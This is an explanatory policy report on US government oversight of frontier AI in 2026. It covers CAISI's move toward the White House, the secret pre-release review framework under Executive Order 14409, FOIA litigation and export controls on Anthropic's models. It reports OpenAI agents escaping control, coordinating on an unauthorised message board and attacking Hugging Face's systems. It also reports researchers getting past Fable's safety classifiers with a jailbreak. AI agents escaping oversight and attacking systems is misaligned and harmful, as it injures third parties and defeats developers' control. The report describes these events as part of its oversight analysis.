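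The pause seems to have been incomplete. In July, NIST posted a joint American and British assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The assessment found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. But Khanna complained that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship, even though the centre was supposed to research these subjects under the AI Action Plan and publish "as appropriate".

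Security is a good reason to withhold details that would help an attacker. But the 2024 reports contained scores and general descriptions, and an attacker would have gained little from knowing that o1 solved 45% of a set of public puzzles. The security argument is weakest for tests of censorship, because an attacker probably wouldn't benefit from learning that a Chinese model avoids questions about the Communist Party.

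### Closer to the White House

CAISI never had the independence of a court or a central bank. It is part of NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department, and the president can dismiss the commerce secretary at any time. The White House could therefore always influence CAISI through the secretary, Howard Lutnick, but in 2026 it began to manage the centre more directly.

The leadership changed first. In April, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost his job as director of America's AI safety agency after four days. Axios says he was reportedly pushed out. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, then also became acting director of the agency.

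The news website The Information reported in October that Lutnick had, about six months earlier, invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the centre. It said three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to the two men. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

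In November the Associated Press described a looser arrangement. Two former government officials said CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, which ABC News ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), does not name the officials, who feared repercussions for people still working there. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI but said in a statement that Trump had set up the Super Intelligence Force, had asked his science advisers for a report on risks, and would ensure continued American leadership.

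Both stories depend on unnamed sources, but they are consistent with each other, and a White House official gave The Information a reason for the change rather than denying it. The informality is itself a problem, because a formal transfer would normally leave a document recording who is in charge and from what date. If staff report informally to one office and formally to another, Congress may not know which office to question about a decision.

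Critics fear that the White House could alter or play down findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in such jobs. Other people think that working closer to Trump could bring the centre more attention and money. The centre's budget is only $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's. Jay Obernolte, who has sponsored a bill to establish the centre in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

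Nobody has shown that the White House changed a test result, but the pause on publication makes such a change much harder to detect. When CAISI published a score, the developer and outside researchers could compare it with their own and object if it looked wrong. The White House also has a stake in the results. It negotiates with the same companies and has asked them to police themselves, so a report that one of their models was dangerous would embarrass both sides.

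The move does not necessarily put CAISI's records beyond FOIA, because Kratsios's office, unlike the president's closest advisers, answers FOIA requests. Members of Congress may have more trouble getting answers. In House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026), Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, says the Commerce Department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years. Her complaint is about the whole department rather than CAISI in particular. She is also in the minority party, and the executive branch feels less obliged to answer individual members than to answer committees.

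### The dispute over British access

Until 2026 the American and British testers mostly helped each other. In June 2024, before the American agreements existed, the US company Anthropic let UK AISI test Claude 3.5 Sonnet ahead of its release. MeriTalk quotes Anthropic as saying that UK AISI then shared its results with its US government counterpart under a memorandum between the two institutes.

In September 2026 the White House, through Cairncross's office, asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico reported the request on 24 September, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day. According to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), officials wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners.

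Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from UK AISI. The company said only a set of US organisations could use it, and it was working with the government to give more partners access, including foreign ones. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, says this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the British.

The security reason makes some sense, because a government will want to repair its own systems before many other people can use a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. But UK AISI would add only a small number of users, is part of a close ally's government, and already had experience handling unreleased models. The delay could also hurt the United States, because CAISI has a fraction of UK AISI's budget and a second team of testers might catch a flaw the first missed, as the work on Anthropic's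 classifiers suggests.

A senior official gave Politico another reason: "Because they're American companies". The official added that the policy for every new frontier model had been for the United States to review it first. If so, the policy was fairly recent, since the two governments had worked together on OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems only a year before.

UK AISI could do little about the White House's request because it has no legal power to demand a model, although Koopman (2026) calls it Britain's "safety watchdog" in *White House tells AI giants to hold models back*. Its director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it lacked access to Anthropic's model. The companies were formally free to refuse the request, but Anthropic had particular reason to be careful because the US government had restricted foreign access to its models in June.

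On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the decision and that developers could again give UK AISI early access. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters account of the story in the Straits Times, describes the change as a softer stance on international safety work. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions. The public learned of both the request and its reversal from newspapers, and the report of the reversal gave no conditions for future models.

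## How does the unpublished American review of new models work?

The White House's procedure for deciding who sees the most capable models first consists of Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 and a seven-page review framework that officials wrote to carry it out. The order is public, but the government has refused to release any of the framework.

### The order, clause by clause

Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up the review. It put three departments in charge: the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the director of the National Security Agency, or NSA) and Homeland Security (through the head of its cybersecurity agency). They had to consult the Commerce Department, but the section does not mention CAISI, which was already testing models.

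Clause (a) calls for a "classified benchmarking process" to measure a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", which would include finding and exploiting flaws in software. Officials must also set the threshold above which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The director of the NSA makes this determination after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and others. Read literally, the clause lets the director choose the threshold, but it is less clear who decides whether a particular model has crossed it. Officials share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

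The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so under the order's text, a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone design a biological weapon would not qualify.

Clause (b) describes the voluntary framework. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is likely to qualify. If it does qualify, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. This access comes before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", and the order sets no limit on how long those partners may have it before the public does.

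The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. The stated aims are to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. Elsewhere, the order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of operators that might get access to covered models. The idea is that a hospital could use the model to find and fix security flaws in its own systems before criminals get an equally capable tool.

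Clause (c), the order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing, limits only section 3. The order leaves agencies' other legal powers intact, and ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used one of them to issue the export-control directive to Anthropic.

The White House pulled an earlier version of the order in May, when technology executives had already gathered for the signing, according to *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026). Officials had considered a review of up to 90 days, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (2026) describes the 90-day review as mandatory. This is probably wrong for the version Trump was due to sign, since Frazier and Rozenshtein report that this version also disclaimed mandatory authority.

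The shorter review was a real concession to developers, because a 90-day wait could have used up most of the time a new model leads its rivals. Companies like Anthropic and OpenAI release new frontier models every few weeks or months, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened a nonprofit's lawsuit over the framework.

### What leaked

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave officials feedback on a draft of the framework before the 1 August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. On 3 August a White House official said the framework was complete. The next day officials went over it with a selected group of companies that also included Meta and Nvidia. Nolan reports that the companies at the White House agreed to the arrangement, but a source told her that only a handful were in the room when officials discussed the framework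 itself.

The benchmark was due on the same day as the framework. In September the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) wrote that the benchmark's deadline appeared to have slipped. The White House's statement concerned the framework, so it did not show that the NSA had finished the benchmark.

Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from Axios' *Scoop*, which relies on several unnamed people with knowledge of the White House meetings. They said the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks. A closed model is one whose weights the developer does not release to the public. The framework does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk".

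Such vague terms give officials wide discretion. The best model in June may be ordinary by December, so a developer cannot tell from the wording alone whether next year's product will be covered. "National security risk" could mean hacking, as in the order, or it could also include biological weapons and many other threats. A large developer can ask officials what they mean, but a company outside the talks has to guess.

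The exclusion of open models is harder to defend on security grounds. Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published, so a check before release is more valuable for an open model than for a closed one. One practical reason for the exclusion is that a list of trusted partners serves no purpose when anyone can download the model. The White House may also have wanted to reassure open developers. Axios' sources say the framework expressly avoids restricting open models after release. But Nolan points out that the exclusion also covers Chinese open models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which worry Washington most. A voluntary American scheme could hardly have compelled those companies to take part anyway.

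During the 30 days, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and "employees would be limited" in their access. Axios does not specify whose employees, but Nolan and Protect Democracy's lawyers take the phrase to mean the developer's own staff. If they are right, this may be one of the framework's more useful provisions, because developers often use a new model internally long before they sell it, and rules about public release don't cover that use.

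However, the provision may come too late to help much. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. This lets reviewers examine roughly what customers will get, but by then the developer's staff may have been using the model for months. In July, for example, escaped OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's researchers traced the escape back to early May, when agents working on an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another. A review in the last month before launch could easily miss the period when something like this happens.

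### One model's path

Suppose a large developer has nearly finished a closed model that is very good at hacking. The table shows how the review would proceed, based on the order, the leaks and the government's descriptions of the records it has withheld.

| Step | What happens | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | The developer asks officials whether the model qualifies | Nothing, unless the developer announces it |
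| Measurement | Officials test the model's cyber capabilities | Neither the questions nor the score |
| Designation | The NSA's threshold determines whether the model is covered | Neither the threshold nor the result |
| Government access | Officials examine the model for up to 30 days | The time limit, but not the dates, the examiners or their findings |
| Choice of partners | Officials clear organisations, drawing on the developer's customer lists | Neither the names nor the criteria |
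| Partner access | Cleared organisations use the model | Sometimes that a limited release is under way, but not when it will end |
| General release | The developer offers the model to everyone | The model, but not whether officials reviewed it or asked for changes |

Axios' sources said that various administration officials, rather than a single agency, would carry out the review, which would make it harder to know whom to hold responsible. The order does not specify what happens if they find something alarming. It gives them no power to delay the release, so in principle they can only advise the developer.

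No published account describes a model going through all these steps. The nearest examples date from June, before officials had finished the framework. When Anthropic brought back Mythos 5 after the export-control directive, it could at first offer the model only to trusted partners designated by government agencies. At about the same time, OpenAI agreed to limit its new models to partners the government had vetted. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) notes that OpenAI did so at the government's request and without a public order. The government has not disclosed the partners' names or its criteria for choosing them in either case.

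### Developers who were not in the room

Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that officials would give details only to companies taking part in the process. Smaller and open-source developers were mostly absent from the August briefings, according to a Semafor report that The Next Web summarises.

Their complaint is partly about cost. A developer that doesn't know the rules can't plan for them, for example by building secure storage and keeping access logs from the start, and may have to make expensive changes just before a launch. Nolan also describes a fear among smaller and open-source labs that buyers will come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Even companies that work with open models don't know whether they could submit one voluntarily.

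The coalition of 28 groups that wrote to Trump on 9 September took up this argument. In the letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation organised with the Center for Democracy and Technology, they warned that a framework known only to the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules in its own favour. The three companies that commented on the draft compete with the developers who never saw it.

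Many smaller companies have less advanced models that the framework would probably not cover, so they can release them without waiting 30 days. Some people Nolan cites think this could help them catch up. The published accounts don't name a small developer that has lost a customer or delayed a product because of the framework. There is little evidence so far that the framework harms competition, but the unequal access to information is well documented, and the government could fix most of it by publishing the procedure.

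Companies that build products on frontier models are also affected, because a rival that becomes a trusted partner may get weeks of work with a better model before anyone else knows about it. The head of Legion LegalTech, which makes AI litigation software for lawyers, supports Protect Democracy's lawsuit (Rothrock (2026), *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock in Support of Plaintiff's Motion*). The order's examples of hospitals and utilities suggest that early access is meant for defence, but outsiders can't check whether the actual partners fit that description.

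### Unclassified, but unpublished

The White House declared the framework complete on 3 August. That day, an official told Axios that even when things are unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Policymakers and other observers had expected to see the details because the order classifies only the benchmark. On 4 August, Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that there were no plans to publish the framework.

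Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that works against authoritarian government, sent FOIA requests to four agencies on 7 August. It asked for the framework's text, the names of participating companies and the legal authority for the review. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a clearing house the administration had set up under the same order to coordinate repairs to software flaws. Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) demand that the agencies explain why they withhold any document and release any parts they can safely separate.

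The Office of the National Cyber Director said it would need more than 20 days to answer its request because it had limited resources. The White House science office said the request had to be submitted another way. The Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau did not acknowledge their requests within the ten days allowed for deciding whether to speed them up.

Protect Democracy sued on 1 September. It asked the court to order an answer by the end of the month, arguing that new models were already going through the review and that Congress would soon have to decide whether to renew a law GOLD EAGLE relied on. Its lawyers acknowledged that such orders are uncommon in FOIA cases, but pointed out that judges had granted them when a public debate was about to move on, as in 2006, over the legal justification for President Bush's warrantless wiretapping. They also stressed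 that they were not seeking the classified benchmark or threshold.

The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The White House science office then released 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that officials had blacked out almost everything. He learned little except that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had been part of the discussions.

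Later that month the two sides reached an agreement about the documents. But on 30 October the government refused to produce the main ones, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. This may not have broken the agreement, because agreements in FOIA cases usually set what an agency will search for and when it must answer, but leave it free to claim exemptions.

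### What the government withheld, and why

With its letter of 30 October, the government supplied a Vaughn index, a list describing each withheld record and the reason for withholding it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) gives a detailed account of both documents, which cover all four agencies. The 30 records run to 60 pages.

| Withheld record | Pages | FOIA exemptions claimed |
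|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI developers which trusted partners officials had cleared, dated 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Officials began clearing partners for early access more than five weeks before they finished the framework, so the first decisions cannot have followed the final rules. They were still clearing partners in mid-September, after Protect Democracy had sued. The index also shows that the government drew the partners from confidential customer lists submitted by companies. An organisation that is not already a customer of a big developer may therefore have little chance of becoming a trusted partner, however badly it needs to protect its systems.

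The government claimed Exemption 1, for classified information, even though the official quoted in August had treated the framework as unclassified. The official may have spoken imprecisely, or officials may have classified the framework after Protect Democracy asked for it, as the law sometimes permits. Either way, the government will need to explain how it could show a classified document to companies in August, since everyone who read it would have needed a security clearance.

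In the letter, officials warned that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". This phrase falls between the standard wording for Secret and for Top Secret information, so it doesn't show whether they had classified the records, or at what level.

Exemption 3 applies when another law forbids disclosure. The government relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects technical details of threats and defences that companies share with the government. A company's report of a new software flaw would fit that description well, but the framework is a much less natural fit because officials wrote it and gave it to the companies.

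The government has a better case under Exemption 4, which covers confidential business information. Companies usually keep their customer lists private, and a developer's rivals would like to see them. But the government itself decides whether to clear a particular customer, so the exemption covers those decisions less clearly. A judge would have to decide whether officials could reveal their decisions without revealing the lists.

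Under Exemption 5, the government claimed three privileges, which protect presidential communications, internal deliberations and lawyers' advice to their clients. These suit the draft executive order, which reportedly includes discussion between the national cyber director's office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. They suit the framework less well, because the deliberations privilege protects debate before a decision but not the decision itself, and the White House had announced that the framework was complete. Exemption 5 is also meant for documents that stay inside the government, but officials had shown the framework to companies.

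The privilege for presidential communications is broader and can cover final documents, but a 2013 ruling limits it. A federal judge in Washington ordered the release of an unclassified directive on foreign aid that President Obama had signed. The administration had circulated the directive widely among agencies and then refused to publish it. If the framework is unclassified, Protect Democracy could make much the same argument and add that companies have seen the document too.

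As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions. If the case continues, the judge can read the records privately before deciding.

### Which parts need to be secret?

The administration could argue that publishing the rules would show a sophisticated adversary what officials check and what they miss. The Next Web called this the best available case for secrecy, but noted in September that the administration had not made it publicly. The October letter mentions damage to national security. The argument is much stronger for some parts of the review than for others.

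The case for secrecy is strongest for the benchmark questions, which even Protect Democracy has not asked for. If they leaked, a developer could train a model on the answers, and the score would no longer show what the model could do. The questions might also reveal hacking techniques the NSA uses or weaknesses it knows about.

Whether to publish the threshold is harder to decide. A developer that knew the exact score might adjust its model to land just below it and avoid the review. But officials may already share their assessments with the largest developers, which would have the most to gain from doing so. A general description could still be useful to the public, such as whether the threshold is the ability to break into a small business or a well-defended bank. It would help attackers little, because they can test a released model themselves.

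There is much less reason to keep the procedure secret. A hacker could do little with knowing which agency receives a model, how long the agency keeps it or how a developer can object to a decision. Officials could redact how they store models and publish the rest. Newspapers have already reported the outline, so secrecy now mainly keeps people from checking whether those reports are accurate.

Publishing the procedure could also improve it. In August OpenAI released a 37-page report on the Hugging Face incident, and independent evaluators published their own analysis the same day. They found that roughly 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Protect Democracy argues that researchers working on this problem cannot know whether the government's review tests for it. The order gives some reason to doubt that it does, since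 its benchmark measures what a model can do, not whether it stays within its developer's limits.

Partner names deserve some protection, at least for a while, because an organisation with early access to a powerful hacking model is an attractive target for thieves. But secret lists make favouritism easy to hide, because a company that gave money to a politician could receive access for the same official reason as a water utility. The government could immediately publish its criteria and the number of partners in each industry, then name the partners once the model is on general sale. A thief would then gain little from knowing who had it first, though some developers would still object to revealing their customers.

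The case for hiding the legal basis is very weak. Knowing which law officials rely on would not help anyone break into a computer. The government can also name a statute without releasing its lawyers' private advice, which it is entitled to protect. When Protect Democracy asked for records identifying the legal authority for the review, the government listed only one, the draft executive order from May, and withheld all seven pages.

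## Are the arrangements voluntary if the government can stop a model?

Executive Order 14409 lets developers skip the government's review. But on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take down two models already in use. Two weeks later, officials asked OpenAI to keep its next model from most customers, and the company agreed. The action against Anthropic bears on whether OpenAI had a real choice.

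### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that it is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that use it to find and repair such flaws. Fable 5 was for the general public, so it had classifiers meant to block dangerous hacking requests.

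On Thursday night Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had got past the safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning. Officials then spent hours on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) describes three calls between Amodei and about half a dozen senior officials, including Lutnick, Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Amodei argued that the bypass was too narrow to be very dangerous, but did not persuade them.

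Lutnick then sent the export-control directive, which required Anthropic to get a licence before letting foreign nationals anywhere in the world use either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check users' nationality, and switched both models off for everyone that night.

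The Commerce Department did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg and Reuters obtained copies within days, so outsiders can be fairly sure of its main terms, though they depend on Anthropic for much of the rest. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company received the letter at 5:21 p.m. and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. A source at the company told Axios that officials had phoned at 1 p.m. and given it 90 minutes to take both models down. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to Anthropic told Reuters the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. If so, officials changed their minds within three days of the launch, but the claim of approval also comes only from the company's side.

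### How good was the security reason?

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, but he didn't explain how. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos. The report relies on one unnamed source, and Anthropic said the White House never raised the suspicion in their talks about the jailbreak. If the suspicion was correct, it was probably a better reason for the order than the jailbreak, and it would explain why officials turned to a law about foreign access.

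Sacks, Trump's adviser, defended the order by citing the jailbreak, which he said Amodei had refused to fix. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the National Security Agency had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof". Amazon's warning is also more credible because Amazon has a stake in Anthropic and stood to lose money if Fable failed.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak gave users nothing new. It reported that several less capable models found the same software flaws when it gave them the same tasks. Amazon had also got Fable to show how an attacker could exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could do this too, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that people defending a computer system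 normally ask. More than a hundred technology and security executives urged the government to lift the order. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) quotes their complaint that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders".

Anthropic's tests are the best evidence against the order, because removing Fable achieves little if other public models can do the same thing. But the company then trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. So it could do roughly what officials had asked within about two weeks, though the new classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests.

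Officials had good reason to act quickly on a credible warning about an unusually capable model. But a ban on foreigners was poorly suited to the danger, because American criminals can use a jailbreak too. Rozenshtein (2026) also points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that export controls could lock out foreign researchers whom Anthropic needs to fix the problem.

An administration official also told Axios that any model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the administration, to make sure the government's own national security systems were ready for it. This reason has little to do with how good Anthropic's safeguards were and would apply equally to a rival's model.

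### Eighteen days of private talks

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick allowed the company to give Mythos 5 to organisations on a list attached to a second letter. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed offline. On 30 June he withdrew all the controls, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

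*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three promises that Anthropic made in return, based on a letter that Reuters saw. Anthropic would look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for its current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could restore the controls if the company broke these promises.

On the same day, Anthropic published a longer list of offers to the government: expanded early access to important models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, computing power for government research, and advance copies of its reports on threats. Nobody outside the talks knows which of these items officials demanded and which Anthropic volunteered.

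Anthropic had worked with CAISI since 2024 under an agreement that was not legally binding. After the talks, it could face another export ban if it refused to cooperate on a future model. Lutnick described the result as approval, which the executive order does not require developers to get. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his post on X, in which he wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

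### A letter in place of a rule

When an agency makes a general rule with public comment, it publishes a proposal, anyone can object, and the agency has to respond to the important objections before the rule takes effect. The process can easily take a year. The rule then applies to every company in the same position.

An is-informed letter takes effect when the company receives it and binds only that company. The department doesn't publish it. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that officials from other departments had not formally reviewed the Anthropic letter. The State, Defense and Energy departments do review applications for ordinary export licences before the bureau grants them.

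There are good reasons to have such a tool. The Commerce Department has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. If it had to propose a public rule first, the buyer could stock up during the comment period. Speed mattered in Anthropic's case too, but secrecy was less useful because hundreds of millions of people could see that the model was no longer available.

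Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual duty to take public comment, so restricting a company by letter doesn't necessarily evade the law. But Lutnick relied partly on section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers emerging technologies essential to national security. That section allows interim controls, including letters to a single company, on technologies identified through an interagency process that includes public comment. In a letter published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four House members from both parties asked whether the department had followed the required process.

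The department could also have followed up more openly. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) suggests that once officials know which technical features worry them, they could publish a control under a temporary category in the export rules. Every developer would then know roughly which models the control covered.

### Where the legal authority looks strong and where it looks weak

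Export law covers "technology" as well as goods. If a company shows controlled technology to a French engineer in its California office, the law can treat this as an export to France, called a deemed export. Rozenshtein, writing in Lawfare three days after the order, thought this gave the government a plausible case, depending on what it was trying to control.

The case is strongest for a model's weights, which are the technology itself. The department could reasonably stop Anthropic's foreign employees from handling them. But ordinary users never receive the weights, because they only send questions to a server and get answers back.

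Officials might argue that some of Fable's answers are themselves controlled technology. The regulations cover information needed to develop or use certain items, such as software for cyberattacks, and Fable might produce such information. Rozenshtein considers this arguable, but notes that it would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's safeguards could not block the dangerous answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Lutnick's letter restricted the models rather than particular answers and identified no controlled item that the models would help someone build.

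The authority looks weakest for remote use, which is how almost everyone uses these models. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, the export-control bureau advised companies that using software over the internet is not an export if the user doesn't receive the technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that the opinions were still on the bureau's website in June. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote use under export controls, which suggests many members thought existing law did not cover it.

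The government could reply that access to a model could amount to a slow transfer of the technology, because a rival can copy some of the model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review doubts that this argument would succeed in court. The regulations do not treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

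The order's reach is also hard to defend. Besides section 4817, Lutnick cited a regulation on military intelligence users in listed countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for worrying about such users. But Lutnick used that worry to restrict all foreigners, including Canadians and Britons, and the firm knows of no precedent for this.

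Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* reached a similar view before the letter's text was known. It found nothing new in the department writing privately to one company, but called the breadth of the order unprecedented and questioned why officials had singled out Anthropic. For several days after the government shut down a major product, even specialist lawyers had to guess which provision the department had used. The article discussed the power to stop exports that might help to develop weapons of mass destruction, which Lutnick had not cited.

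Anthropic negotiated instead of challenging the order in court. Its customer Legion, a legal software company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later. Courts are reluctant to decide whether a withdrawn order was lawful, so the withdrawal made a ruling less likely. The department can still use the same legal theory against another developer.

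### OpenAI's limited launch

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was nearly ready while Fable was offline. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices, Cairncross's and Kratsios's, asked the company to release the model first to a small set of government-approved partners. It describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Lutnick also spoke to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on 24 June. A source said Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model.

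On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 for selected partners only. The government issued no public order. In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said it was acting at the government's request and had "shared" the partners' participation with officials. The day before the launch, Altman told staff in a memo quoted by The Information that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that in practice OpenAI sent names and the government gave feedback.

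OpenAI called this a short-term step and said it should not become the "long-term default". The restriction lasted about two weeks. Holmberg (2026) writes in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that the White House cleared a general release after technical tests and talks with OpenAI's executives, and the company set the launch for 9 July.

### When does a request become coercion?

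Jawboning is informal government pressure on a private party to do something that no law has ordered. Officials may ask, argue and criticise freely, but the First Amendment prohibits them from using threats to make a private company suppress speech that they could not lawfully suppress themselves.

The leading case is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island had created a commission that listed books it thought unsuitable for young people. The commission could not ban a book or prosecute anyone, but it wrote to a book distributor, thanked him in advance for his cooperation and reminded him that it could recommend prosecutions for obscenity. It also sent its lists to the police, and an officer visited the distributor to ask what he had done about the listed books. He stopped selling them. The publishers sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them because people do not lightly ignore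 "thinly veiled threats" from officials.

In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the gun-rights group accused New York's financial regulator of pressing insurers to drop it. The group said she privately told Lloyd's that she would go easier on unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this, if true, would be unlawful coercion. To decide whether an official coerced someone, courts consider four factors, none of which is decisive alone: the official's wording and tone, the official's power over the listener, whether the listener understood the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences for refusing.

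Such cases are hard to bring because the company under pressure often needs the official's goodwill and doesn't want to sue. Other people harmed by the pressure can try to sue, but *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) shows how hard it is for them to succeed. Two states and five social media users claimed that the Biden administration had pushed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding whether officials had coerced anyone. The platforms had their own reasons for removing posts, and had begun removing them before many of their conversations with officials. The users could not show that a particular official had caused a particular platform to remove their posts, or that this was likely to happen again.

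Even a good claim may not win damages. After the gun group won in the Supreme Court, an appeals court ruled in 2025 that the group could not get damages from the regulator because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

### Applying the test to both companies

In Anthropic's case, the calls from officials on 12 June look much more like pressure than persuasion. The officials included Commerce Secretary Lutnick, who could impose export controls and did so the same day. If the company's account of the 90-minute deadline is accurate, that call would also have been hard to take as a request. Once Lutnick sent the letter, Anthropic was under a formal order, and the main legal question became whether he had the power to give it.

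The promises that ended the controls are closer to the *Vullo* case, since Lutnick lifted a penalty in return for cooperation that went well beyond one jailbreak. But a First Amendment claim would be hard to make, because a court would first have to decide that releasing a model counts as speech, which is unsettled. Anthropic might also argue that officials were punishing it for its opinions. Defense Secretary Hegseth celebrated the order, and a federal judge ruled in August that the Pentagon had violated the company's constitutional rights by blacklisting it earlier. Sacks denied any link between the two disputes.

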